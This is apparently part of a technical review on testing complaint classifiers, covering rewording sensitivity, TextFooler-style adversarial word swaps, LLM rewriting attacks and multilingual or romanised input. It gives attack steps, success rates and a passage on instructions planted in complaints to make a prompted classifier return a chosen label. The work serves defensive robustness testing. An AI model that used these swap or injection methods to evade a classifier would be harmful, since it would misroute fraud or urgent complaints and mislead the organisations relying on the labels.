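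More capable models aren't always more consistent, though. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score robots' actions from images and written instructions, and found that larger models in two families tended to be more sensitive to rewording. Letting a model reason before answering made GPT-5.1 more stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026), recent GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, handled the same problem differently when it was put in scientific wording. Claude Opus 4.8 had solved every case in formal wording, so it was able to solve the problem itself. Both tasks are very different from sorting complaints, but the results are a reason not to assume that a better model will be more consistent. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, reaches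 a similar conclusion about scale from studies of older models.

The remaining flips seem to concentrate in close cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models decide which conditions an automated checker could verify and which needed judgement. When the researchers put the same conditions into different sentence templates, Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of the borderline conditions and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. GPT-4o had looked almost stable when the researchers paraphrased the conditions, because it gave nearly the same answer to everything. Testing with one kind of rewording therefore isn't enough.

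An organisation that uses a language model to classify complaints should also test reworded instructions, because the prompt is part of the classifier. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a model gave less consistent verdicts on the same texts when its instructions were rephrased, although Kimi K2.5 was nearly unaffected when checking whether answers matched their sources.

Nobody seems to have published a test of reworded complaints on the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. When clear complaints are reworded, these models would probably change their answers less often than the models in Priest's audit, and they might hardly ever change a product label. There is little evidence that they have solved the problem for close calls, such as whether a payment made at a scammer's prompting counts as authorised. A bank can check this on its own complaints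 by having staff pick out a few hundred close calls, rewriting each in several ways and running every version through the model twice.

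## Testing with adversarial word substitutions

An adversarial word substitution test searches for word changes that alter a classifier's label for a complaint. A program takes a complaint that the classifier labels correctly and swaps words, checking the output as it goes, until the label changes or the program reaches its swap limit. This can find failures that depend on one particular word, which rewriting complaints in a few ordinary styles can miss.

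The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the program finds a version that the classifier gets wrong. Many papers give the accuracy after the attack instead. If the program leaves already misclassified texts alone, the two are related by

accuracy after the attack = accuracy before × (1 − attack success rate)

If word substitutions reduce a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 44%, the attack success rate is 50%, because half of the texts it had classified correctly are now misclassified. The accuracy drop and the success rate mean little unless a human reader would still give the altered texts their original labels, and researchers disagree about how often that is true.

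### The search

The standard program for adversarial word substitution is TextFooler. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to attack classifiers of news and reviews.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score for the correct label falls. If F_Y(X) is the score for the correct label Y on text X, and X∖w is the text without word w, the influence of w is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w). If the deletion changes the label, the program adds the amount by which the new label's score rose.
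2. **Propose replacements.** Starting with the most influential word, the program looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings that researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Other programs use a thesaurus, or hide the word and have BERT guess what belongs in the gap.
3. **Filter them.** The program keeps only replacements with the same part of speech. A second model turns the text before and after the swap into two vectors, and the program drops the replacement if the vectors are too far apart.
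4. **Test what is left.** If some replacements change the label, the program picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

A tester can add a budget, such as 20% of the words, after which the program gives up.

Suppose the linear classifier from the first worked example, which sends complaints scoring at least 1.0 to the fraud team, also gives "stolen" a weight of 0.8. The complaint is "Someone made an unauthorised payment with my stolen card".

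| Step | Result | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 | 2.3, caught |
| Rank the words | Deleting "unauthorised" costs 1.2, "stolen" 0.8, "payment" 0.3, any other word nothing | |
| First swap | "unauthorised" becomes "unapproved" | 1.1, caught |
| Second swap | "stolen" becomes "pilfered" | 0.3, missed |

The program changed two of the nine words, or 22%. It would have failed with a budget of 20%, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. The program could also have replaced the original word with "missing" instead of "pilfered". "Missing" sounds more natural and causes the same misclassification, but it changes the meaning, because a card can go missing without being stolen. The part-of-speech filter would not catch this change, since both words are adjectives here.

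### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the model's internals. For a linear classifier, the attacker reads the weights. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each word's vector would increase the error. A black-box attack, such as TextFooler, uses only the model's outputs. TextFooler needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels. Against BERT, it made an average of 357 queries for each news item of about 43 words and 1,134 for each film review of about 215 words.

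An organisation testing its own classifier should use the model's weights, if it has them, to choose which words to replace. Singh and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the words in tests of their linear model. Accuracy fell from 88% to 62% when they chose the words by weight, but only to 82% when they used LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence from the outputs alone. A bank that buys a classifier and can see only its outputs might therefore conclude that it is much more robust to changes in wording than it is.

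Attackers can also write texts that fool one model and then use them on another. This didn't work very well in experiments by Jin and colleagues, where two simpler networks still correctly classified about 85% of the film reviews that had fooled BERT. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack designed to transfer between models, with success rates close to 100% on film reviews against BERT and two older kinds of network. Keeping a classifier's outputs secret therefore protects it less than it used to seem, at least for long texts with two possible labels.

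### The Wells Fargo tests

Singh and colleagues trained three product classifiers on 17,000 CFPB complaints, then attacked them by replacing up to 30% of the words in the 2,147 test complaints. They used the weights of the SVM and the trees, and the gradient of the network, to find influential words, and took replacements from general-purpose embeddings.

| Test complaints | Linear SVM | Boosted trees | Neural network |
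| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Random words replaced | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| Influential words replaced | 62% | 73% | 68% |
| The same, filtered by part of speech | 61% | 74% | 64% |
| The same, filtered by BERT | 53% | 68% | 61% |

A model that always predicted "credit reporting or collection" would score 61%, because 1,307 of the 2,147 complaints belong to that group. The linear model scored 53% under targeted swaps. If the swaps had only removed useful words, the model would probably have fallen back on the largest group and scored about 61%. The lower score suggests that the new words often pointed to a wrong product.

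That last row is odd, because a filter should weaken an attack by removing options. When Jin and colleagues removed their similarity filter, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. In the Wells Fargo test, however, adding a filter strengthened the attack. The likely reason is that BERT filled the gap with the most probable word, which need not be a synonym. In "I want to close my ___ account", both "checking" and "loan" are probable. If such swaps made the attack stronger, the classifier was right to change its label.

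Singh and colleagues call the attacks "semantic preserving", but they report no check by human readers. Such a check would be useful, because some word swaps in an earlier paper from the same group changed the meaning of the text. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on classifiers of Amazon electronics reviews. One reviewer complained that it was difficult to find a station with good reception. Replacing "good" with "fantastic" cut the model's probability of a negative review from 0.56 to 0.33, but failing to get fantastic reception is a much milder complaint than failing to get good reception. In another review, "not beneficial" became "not enormously beneficial". The group also collected swaps that had worked on one network into general rules for attacking others. One rule replaced "first" with "second", which would change a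 fact in a complaint about a first missed payment.

The source of the replacements also affected the scores. When the 2021 study took them from embeddings trained on CFPB complaints, the linear model scored 72% instead of 62%, and the neural network 77% instead of 68%. Singh and colleagues explain that these replacements change the text vectors less because they come from the same domain as the test data. A linear model has no weight for a word it never saw in training, so part of the drop to 62% may reflect the number of unfamiliar words rather than a subtle weakness that only an attacker could find.

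The study is mainly of historical interest. It used a single sample and reported no confidence intervals. However, the gap between random and targeted word swaps is too large to be due to chance, and it is not limited to older models.

### Success rates against published models

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy more than the Wells Fargo attacks reduced the linear model's. The results in the table come from Jin and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 texts of each kind. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

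| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News items, four topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 87% |
| Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 85% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 93% |

When the researchers instead replaced the same share of words in the news items but chose them at random, BERT still classified 80.8% of the items correctly. Classifying news by topic is the closest of these tasks to sorting complaints by product.

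Organisations often build a classifier by fine-tuning a published model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked 20 such models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Six attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 30% to 78%. The set included FinBERT, a model tuned on financial text. But the researchers attacked every model with film and product reviews, even those made for detecting hate speech or judging the sentiment of Japanese text. A model used far outside its own task may give nearly arbitrary answers, so a successful attack on it is weak evidence about its robustness.

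Comparing related models in pairs is more useful. In eight of ten pairs, the attacks succeeded more often after further fine-tuning. Texts that had fooled the original model also fooled the fine-tuned one in 71% or 79% of cases (the paper gives both figures). A bank that fine-tunes a public model should therefore run the attacks on its own version rather than rely on someone else's test of the original.

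### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Jin and colleagues had two human judges label a mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews. The judges' labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases, and they rated the similarity in meaning at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people will call two long texts "similar" if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". In one text, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier could reasonably call negative.

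The researchers then tightened TextFooler's filters until judges agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack success rate on BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five collections of texts. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. Most of the drop came from requiring each new word to be closer to the old one. The attacks that still succeeded look like real errors. In one, changing "film" to "films" in a sentence changed BERT's classification from negative to positive.

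Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a similar result by another route. They had people rate single swaps in context. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. An attack usually makes several swaps, and the researchers counted it as valid only if every swap was. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks with i swaps, then

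share of valid attacks ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

With q = 0.24, the chance that a text keeps its meaning is 24% after one swap, 6% after two and about 1% after three. Overall, around 4% of TextFooler's altered texts would keep their meaning, and 1% for the worst of the four attacks. The formula assumes that swaps are independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true shares are probably even lower, because readers rarely find a text more faithful after more changes. If 4% is right, TextFooler's 90% success rate on their Yelp reviews falls to under 4%, close to the 5.3% that Morris and colleagues found with stricter filters.

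Word substitution attacks often propose words that change the meaning of a text. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that an attack based on WordNet, an electronic thesaurus, had replaced in news items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense of the word. In a complaint, this kind of error could replace "charge", meaning a bank fee, with "accusation". Embeddings and BERT did worse by this standard, with fewer than one synonym in the right sense per 30 candidates. The standard is strict, because Chiang and Lee counted only synonyms that WordNet lists, and people reword things in many ways that no thesaurus records. Automatic filters don't reliably catch bad substitutions. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*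 (2021) gives an example in which "compelling" became "unconvincing" in a film review, reversing the verdict.

But a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The participants labelled 88.8% of the originals correctly and 71.9% of the texts altered by nine different attacks. For two of the attacks, they got 55.4% right, little better than chance. For TextFooler they got 85.9%, which wasn't significantly different from their score on the originals.

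This is compatible with an estimate that 96% of TextFooler's successes are invalid, because the two studies apply different standards. A word swap can garble a sentence in a film review and still leave it clear that the reviewer liked the film. An adversarial example only has to keep the label a human would give it, so many of TextFooler's texts expose errors even though they are poor paraphrases. The same would apply to a product classifier, since a garbled complaint about a mortgage is still about a mortgage. Classifying remedy or urgency depends on details, so those tests need the stricter standard, which requires a good paraphrase.

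The high published rates are therefore partly an artefact, to a degree that depends on the label. None of the human studies used complaints, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 88% to 62% in the Wells Fargo test would remain if readers checked the altered complaints.

### Whether anyone would send such a text

Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. The researchers conclude that existing attacks are impractical where humans are involved. Spam and fake news, for example, have to convince a reader, and clumsy wording makes them less convincing.

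One reply is that people already file machine-reworded complaint templates, some of them barely readable, as the letter with 8,397 copies in the CFPB data shows. Someone who sells such letters may want to get past a duplicate filter, and the letters don't have to read well to do that. Morris and colleagues note that some uses call for fewer or looser constraints, and that how suspicious a text seems depends on where it appears. An organisation that receives garbled complaints still has to route them, so it can't dismiss a failure on garbled text as unrealistic.

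The reply is right about the style of the text but less convincing about the attack. The letters don't show why the software changed the words, and nothing suggests that it had access to a classifier's scores. Without those scores, synonym software is closer to random swaps, which took two points off the linear model's result in the Wells Fargo test, than to targeted ones, which took off 26. To target the swaps, a seller would need hundreds of queries for each letter, but a complaint portal takes days or weeks to answer and may not reveal the label. A firm that files thousands of complaints could slowly learn which letters get results, or practise on a public model and hope that the same texts work on the real one. Organisations should take this more seriously when a label releases money or speeds up a case than when it only selects a team.

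Targeted swaps are useful even without an attacker, because they show which words a classifier depends on. If replacing only the word "unauthorised" changes the labels of 40 of 200 fraud complaints, the classifier is probably already mislabelling fraud complaints from real customers who never use that word.

### Large language models and character noise

Large language models resist older kinds of attack much better than BERT. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. A fixed set of edits, which included typos, random characters, synonyms and blind paraphrases, fooled either model in at most about 1% of cases.

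The researchers then had a language model rewrite each text up to eight times, with feedback on whether the last version had worked. This succeeded in 47–97% of cases against GPT-4o and 61–100% against Llama, and cost about seven cents a text with GPT-4o. The attacker had access only to the labels. Using GPT-4o to attack Llama, as an outsider might, still worked in 48–93% of cases.

These rates have the same weakness as TextFooler's, because a model judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning. When the researchers read the output of a simpler version of their attack, they found that many of the spam messages had shrunk to fragments, which Llama had still rated as very similar to the originals. A message that has lost its spam content is no longer spam, and a fraud complaint rewritten until GPT-4o classifies it as a billing query may likewise no longer describe fraud. Both models are also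 several generations old. Newer ones may be harder to fool, but Sultana and colleagues point out that the attack improves too, since a language model writes the texts.

A prompted classifier is also vulnerable to planted instructions, where the complainant adds a sentence telling the model which label to return. In the same study, these instructions worked in at most 6% of cases on GPT-4o but in 38–100% on Llama. A human reader would spot such a sentence at once, but writing one takes no skill and no queries to the model, so anyone testing a prompted classifier should try a few.

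A misspelling that drops one letter harms a word-count model as much as deleting the word, whereas transformers can often recover. Qin and colleagues found that attacks on whole words succeeded more often than TextBugger, an attack that mostly alters characters. The evidence on large language models is mixed. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) cites research in which changing one character in a question could noticeably affect a model's accuracy, which seems hard to reconcile with the 1% that Sultana and colleagues found for fixed edits. The difference in tasks probably explains this, since a question may depend on one number or name, while a complaint usually describes its subject several times. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that earlier studies each tried a few edits of their own, which left no overall picture of how different kinds of character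 noise affect models.

Ordinary typing errors matter more in complaints than adversarial ones, because customers make them every day. A tester can take common misspellings from the organisation's own complaints, insert them at several rates, such as 1%, 5% and 10% of words, and plot recall against the rate. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) likewise uses a fixed list of surface edits instead of a full search. Fixed edits are easier to repeat on the next version of a classifier, though they show less about worst-case performance.

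### Running the test on complaints

The tester can choose complaints by the same rules as for a rewording test. Before the search, the tester should lock the words that carry facts: amounts, dates, names, product names, and words like "never" or "first". The other words to lock depend on the label. Changing "chest pain" to "chest discomfort" may alter how urgent a hospital complaint is, so a hospital can't reuse a list made for a bank.

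Replacements should come from embeddings trained on complaints where possible, since these contain words that complainants use. A stricter filter also helps. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* rejects any swap that changes the part of speech or makes the text more than 25% more surprising to a language model, and the researchers confirmed in a user study that the texts kept their labels after the remaining swaps. There's little need for an elaborate search. With strict filters, Morris and colleagues got a success rate of 10.6% on short film reviews using TextFooler's simple search, which took 27 queries per text. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best altered texts, reached 12.0% but took about 4,400 queries per text.

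The tester should also swap the same number of randomly chosen words in each complaint. If random swaps cause nearly as many errors as targeted ones, the replacements are probably garbling the text, and the filters need to be stricter.

People should then label the altered complaints that changed the classifier's output, without seeing that output. Unaltered complaints should be mixed in, because readers mislabel some of those too (11% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues). Suppose the program finds a label-changing version for 300 of 500 correctly classified complaints, and readers agree that 45 of these still deserve the original label. The raw success rate is 60% and the confirmed rate is 9%. The confirmed rate is a minimum, because the program stopped at the first version that changed the classifier's label. For some of the other 255 complaints, a different version might have done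 so while still deserving the original label. The tester can exclude the rejected swaps and run the search again on those complaints.

Both rates describe the worst case, so they are most useful for comparing two classifiers, and only if both face the same search, filters and budget. Morris and colleagues showed that different filters had distorted an earlier comparison of two attacks. TextFooler had appeared to beat an older attack that used a genetic algorithm, but with the same filters, the older search succeeded more often. TextFooler's advantage had come from allowing worse replacements.

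## Testing other languages, dialects and mixed-language complaints

Writing a complaint in a language that was rare in the training complaints changes nearly all of its words, while a word substitution attack changes only a few. Customers who do this aren't trying to fool the classifier. Others mix two languages in one message (code-mixing) or write their language in Latin letters (romanisation).

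Mixing languages and writing Indian languages in Roman script are both common in India. *GENDIS* (2026) used a language model to tag a sample of Indian YouTube comments and found two or more languages in 32% of them. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity. Users had romanised more than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones. Neither collection consists of complaints, but a complaints office with the same users would probably see similar writing.

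### What happens inside the classifier

Suppose a linear classifier trained on English receives a complaint in Tamil. None of the words are in its vocabulary, so every word count x_w is zero, and the score for each category c reduces to a constant:

score_c(x) = b_c + Σ_w β_cw · x_w = b_c

The constant is usually highest for the most common category, so the classifier gives every Tamil complaint that label. Its accuracy on Tamil is therefore the share of Tamil complaints that belong in that category.

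Code-mixed complaints can cause worse errors than complaints written entirely in another language, because the classifier recognises some of the words. In "Mere account se payment kat gaya, maine authorise nahi kiya", a customer reports a payment they didn't authorise. An English vocabulary contains "account", "payment" and "authorise", but lacks "nahi" ("not").

*Automated Classification of Cybercrime Complaints using Transformer-based Language Models for Hinglish Texts* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that may have defaulted to the most common category. The study used 85,875 real complaints from India's cybercrime centre, many of them in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Financial fraud made up 61% of all the complaints. One boosted-tree model, built on tf-idf features, had an accuracy of 65%, an average precision of 43% and an F1 of 52%. A model that always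 predicted "financial fraud" would get almost exactly these figures if fraud made up about 65% of the test complaints. The dominance of one category could have caused such defaulting even if every complaint had been in English.

A transformer breaks an unfamiliar word into pieces, called tokens, whose vectors it learned mostly from other words. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) gives a German example in which the language model Llama 2 keeps "heute" ("today") whole but splits the South Tyrolean form "heinte" into "he" and "inte". In the paper's Italian data, the share of words that Llama 2 splits into three or more tokens rises from 51% in standard Italian to 75% in dialect.

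Arabic is different because Llama 2 already splits standard Arabic into nearly single letters, and dialect adds hardly any fragments. Srivastava and Chiang trained the model further on standard text, some of it with random typing errors, then fitted classifiers on standard examples and tested them on dialect. Accuracy at sorting German requests by purpose rose from 61.1% to 65.4% after training on clean text and to 71.2% after training on text with errors. Accuracy at sorting Arabic texts by topic was 76.8% after training on clean text and 77.6% after training on text with errors. Training on text with errors apparently helps most when dialect differs from the standard language mainly in spelling.

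Fragmentation also uses up a model's length limit. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) introduces a test of short customer support messages in 12 languages. An English model's tokeniser needed 160 tokens for a typical Bengali message of 116 characters, but only 55 for a typical German message of 172. At those rates, a 963-character complaint, the average length in McKenna's CFPB data, would take about 310 tokens in German and 1,330 in Bengali. A model limited to 512 tokens would lose more than half of the Bengali complaint. Within the limit, token counts correlated only weakly with accuracy across the 12 languages (−0.34 for the English model and −0.17 for a multilingual one).

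Language models can also fail after they seem to have understood the message. When a user asked in romanised Hindi what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy, GPT-4o described the message as a general inquiry but labelled it "insufficient information" instead of "non-emergency". Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 assess the reasoning Qwen3-32B wrote for romanised messages it misclassified. On the real messages, the reasoning showed adequate understanding in 73% of the Hindi errors but only 26% of the Telugu ones. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the judge was also a model, so these figures are approximate. If they're roughly right, clearer label definitions might help with Hindi but would do little for Telugu.

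### Translating first or using one multilingual model

In a translate-first design, a translation system turns each complaint into English and an English classifier labels it. The organisation then needs labelled complaints only in English. Labelled data are expensive, and *Identifying Complaints from Product Reviews* (Singh, Haque and colleagues) describes that cost as a barrier to detecting complaints in languages such as Hindi. The other design uses one model, pretrained on many languages, for all complaints.

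*T3L* (2023) reports that the performance of multilingual models, which most researchers had favoured, varies a lot between languages and tasks, and it gets better results by translating and classifying in separate steps. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023) also found that translating first did better on most classification tasks. Translation did best on tasks that need complex reasoning, while multilingual models did better on shallower tasks such as sentiment. Translation might therefore suit remedy labels better than product labels, but neither paper used complaints, and multilingual models have improved a great deal since 2023.

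Khullar and colleagues compared the designs on real messages. They used GPT-4o for translation and scored the designs by F1, weighted by the size of each category.

| Text given to the classifier | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Romanised, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
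| Romanised, restored to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Translating messages into English improved results on romanised messages but made them somewhat worse on messages the models could already handle. Restoring romanised messages to their native script worked better than translating them, probably because it keeps the customer's own words.

Translation fails when the label depends on the difference between two things that English describes with the same word. A German phone customer who writes "Ich habe den Vertrag widerrufen" has used the right to withdraw from a contract made online or by phone, normally within 14 days, and can usually get her money back. One who writes "Ich habe den Vertrag gekündigt" has ended the contract from some later date. Both sentences can be translated as "I cancelled the contract". The English classifier then can't distinguish the refund from the ordinary termination,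 and a tester who reads only the English text won't see why it failed.

A multilingual model processes the original words but may not have learned enough about them. Khan and Kumar K S tested one that assigned messages to billing, technical and other departments. It classified 77% of all messages correctly, but only 63% of those in the Indian-language group. On the 156 code-mixed and romanised messages, it scored 79% and the English model scored 85%. That difference could be due to chance, but the multilingual model showed no advantage. Khan and Kumar K S suggest that what it learned about Hindi and Arabic may be tied to those languages' own scripts.

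A fine-tuned version of the English model scored 96% on the code-mixed messages and 74% on the native-language ones. A team that tested only Hinglish would have concluded that this model could handle Hindi.

Whichever design an organisation uses, its average score can improve while the classifier misses more urgent cases. When Khullar and colleagues told GPT-4o to rewrite every message in clean native script and reason step by step before answering, its weighted F1 on romanised messages rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but its recall on emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Applying the same procedure only to messages that GPT-4o had first labelled "insufficient information" raised recall on emergencies to 69.3%. The experiment changed the text and the reasoning together, so it doesn't show which change lowered recall when the procedure was applied to every message.

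### Building the test set

The tester should start with real complaints in each language. These are hard to find because automatic language detection works worst on the texts this test needs most. In *GENDIS*, the model sometimes labelled romanised comments in local languages as "Other". Speakers of each language should therefore check a random sample of the complaints that the detector couldn't identify, as well as some that it labelled as English.

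Each language needs its own sample of a reasonable size. Khan and Kumar K S use between 21 and 30 messages per language. If a classifier gets 24 of 28 right, its accuracy is 86%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 94%. A few hundred complaints per language would give a usable overall accuracy figure for each.

People who speak the language should label the original texts, not translations. How often they agree also shows whether the texts are hard for everyone. Khullar and colleagues' annotators agreed on 87.9% of a sample of native-script messages and 87.1% of a sample of romanised ones. Each sample had only about 100 messages, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but romanised text evidently didn't confuse the annotators much.

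Translated complaints can help where real ones are scarce, provided that speakers of the language check them. Malaysha, El-Haj and colleagues (2024, *AraFinNLP 2024*) built the Moroccan part of an Arabic banking test from machine translations, and native speakers edited about 67% of the sentences. Not every edit fixed a serious mistake, but without the edits some translation errors would have looked like classifier errors. Each translation must also be in the same set, training or test, as its original.

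The test should include romanised complaints and complaints that switch language within a sentence. Script and language don't always match. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) gives a sentence in which most of the Hindi is in Latin letters, while the English words "office" and "traffic" are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. If the organisation has few such complaints, speakers of the language can retype some of its native-script complaints as they would on their own phones.

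Leaving out accents causes a milder version of the problem in languages normally written in Latin script. For example, Polish "płacę" ("I pay") becomes "place", which an English vocabulary may well contain.

### Why translated test sets can look easier

Translators tend to use standard spelling and complete sentences, but real customers often don't. A translated complaint also follows the structure of its English source, so a system that translates complaints into English before classifying them can recover something close to the original sentence. Translated complaints also describe the source country's problems, so a set translated from US complaints would include many about credit bureaus but none about the payment apps people use in India.

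For their second test set, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts of each language. In Hindi and Punjabi, the gap between scripts was smaller on these translations than on real messages, so a tester with only the translations would have underestimated the problem. In Kannada and Telugu the gap was large on both sets, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about three points on both. Translated sets are sometimes misleading, and a tester can't tell when without some real complaints for comparison.

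Texts that a language model writes from scratch can be easier still to classify. Khan and Kumar K S had a model write each message to fit a given department, then label it again without seeing the intended answer. They dropped the 9% of messages whose two labels differed, including a fifth of those meant for "other". This removed mistakes, but also the ambiguous messages that cause trouble in practice. On the remaining messages, logistic regression on tf-idf scored 91.9% across 12 languages with only about 80 dedicated training messages in each. Few complaint offices could expect a word-count model to learn Tamil from so few real complaints. Gemma4-31b, a recent language model, agreed with the intended labels on 97.2% of the messages. This suggests that short, clear messages in major languages are no longer difficult to classify, but it is weak evidence about messy ones.

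### Reporting recall and referral rates

For each language, the tester should report recall for every category and the referral rate (the share of complaints the classifier leaves for a person to decide). Recall alone can hide a large difference, as in Khullar and colleagues' results, which are averages over four language models.

| Correct label and script | Labelled emergency | Labelled non-emergency | Labelled insufficient information |
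| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, native | 66.8% | 21.2% | 11.9% |
| Emergency, romanised | 65.4% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency, native | 3.8% | 83.4% | 12.8% |
| Non-emergency, romanised | 7.4% | 67.4% | 25.2% |

Recall on emergencies is nearly the same in both scripts, but the missed emergencies are labelled differently. If staff promptly read everything labelled "insufficient information", the dangerous errors are emergencies labelled as non-emergencies, and people who write in romanised script are safer. If the system automatically replies with a request for more detail, about a third of emergencies are delayed in either script. In both cases, romanised non-emergencies are labelled "insufficient information" twice as often, so their senders wait longer or answer more questions.

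Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the charity. They take the 41 million people it has reached since 2014, assume that 56% write in romanised script, and apply an average performance loss of 8.6%. The gap is real, but the estimate is a rough illustration because it treats the loss as a share of messages and assumes that each person sends one message to a model.

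### Separating language from subject

People who write in different languages may also complain about different things. Suppose 80% of a bank's English complaints concern cards and 20% concern transfers abroad, while the shares for Spanish complaints are 40% and 60%. Suppose also that recall on card complaints is 0.95 in both languages, and recall on transfer complaints is 0.70 in English and 0.65 in Spanish.

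English accuracy = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

Spanish accuracy = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.77

Spanish accuracy at the English mix = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.89

Transfer complaints are hard to classify in either language, and their larger share among Spanish complaints accounts for 12 points of the 13-point gap. Spanish-speaking customers still get worse service, but more Spanish training data would do little to fix that. Classifying transfer complaints more accurately would help both groups.

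Benchmarks can avoid the problem by balancing their labels. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a test of instructions that mix English with romanised Indian languages, does so for this reason. Balancing can't remove differences within a category, though. Spanish complaints about transfers, for example, might involve different countries or scams from the English ones. Bilingual speakers can control for those differences by translating a few hundred of the Spanish complaints into English. If the classifier makes the same mistake on both versions, the complaint is probably hard to classify for reasons other than language.

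The 453 translated health prompts had the same content in native and romanised script, so different medical problems can't explain why the romanised versions scored 5.4 points lower on average. A gap remained when Khullar and colleagues looked only at prompts that a model had apparently understood in both scripts. Weighted F1 on those prompts was 74.7 in English, 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in romanised script.

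### Results on complaints and bank queries

The Indian cybercrime complaints are the closest evidence to the question. Rani and colleagues fine-tuned general transformers and versions pretrained on Hinglish.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| HingBERT | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| RoBERTa | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| HingRoBERTa | 74.4% | 71.5% |

With Hinglish adaptation, accuracy rose by two or three points in Rani and colleagues' tests, but F1 rose by only 0.3 and 0.6. They call the adaptation critical, but these figures support a weaker claim. Because accuracy rose more than F1, much of the gain may be in the largest category. They also scored all complaints together, so the gain can't be traced to the Hinglish ones.

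Malaysha and colleagues' Arabic test shows a larger loss. Eleven teams built classifiers to sort bank queries into 77 purposes, with training data in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and Palestinian Arabic. The test also included Moroccan, Saudi and Tunisian queries, which made up 53% of the total. The team that had led on the development data fell from an F1 of 0.985 to 0.821 and finished fifth. If its system still scored 0.985 on the two familiar varieties, it scored about 0.68 on the new ones. Malaysha and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the development data, in which case the system also did worse on the familiar varieties. The winners, who had added other dialects to their training data, scored 0.877. A support vector machine using simple word features came last with 0.491.

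These queries are short translations and adaptations of English ones, not complaints. The survey *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) adds that such sets don't show how often each problem occurs in everyday banking.

No published study seems to report a complaint classifier's recall separately for each language, or to compare translate-first and multilingual designs on complaints. The best evidence on romanised text comes from health messages and from models at least a year old, and current models may well have narrowed the gap. Romanisation is not a problem for an organisation whose customers speak Spanish and English.

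### Dialect benchmarks

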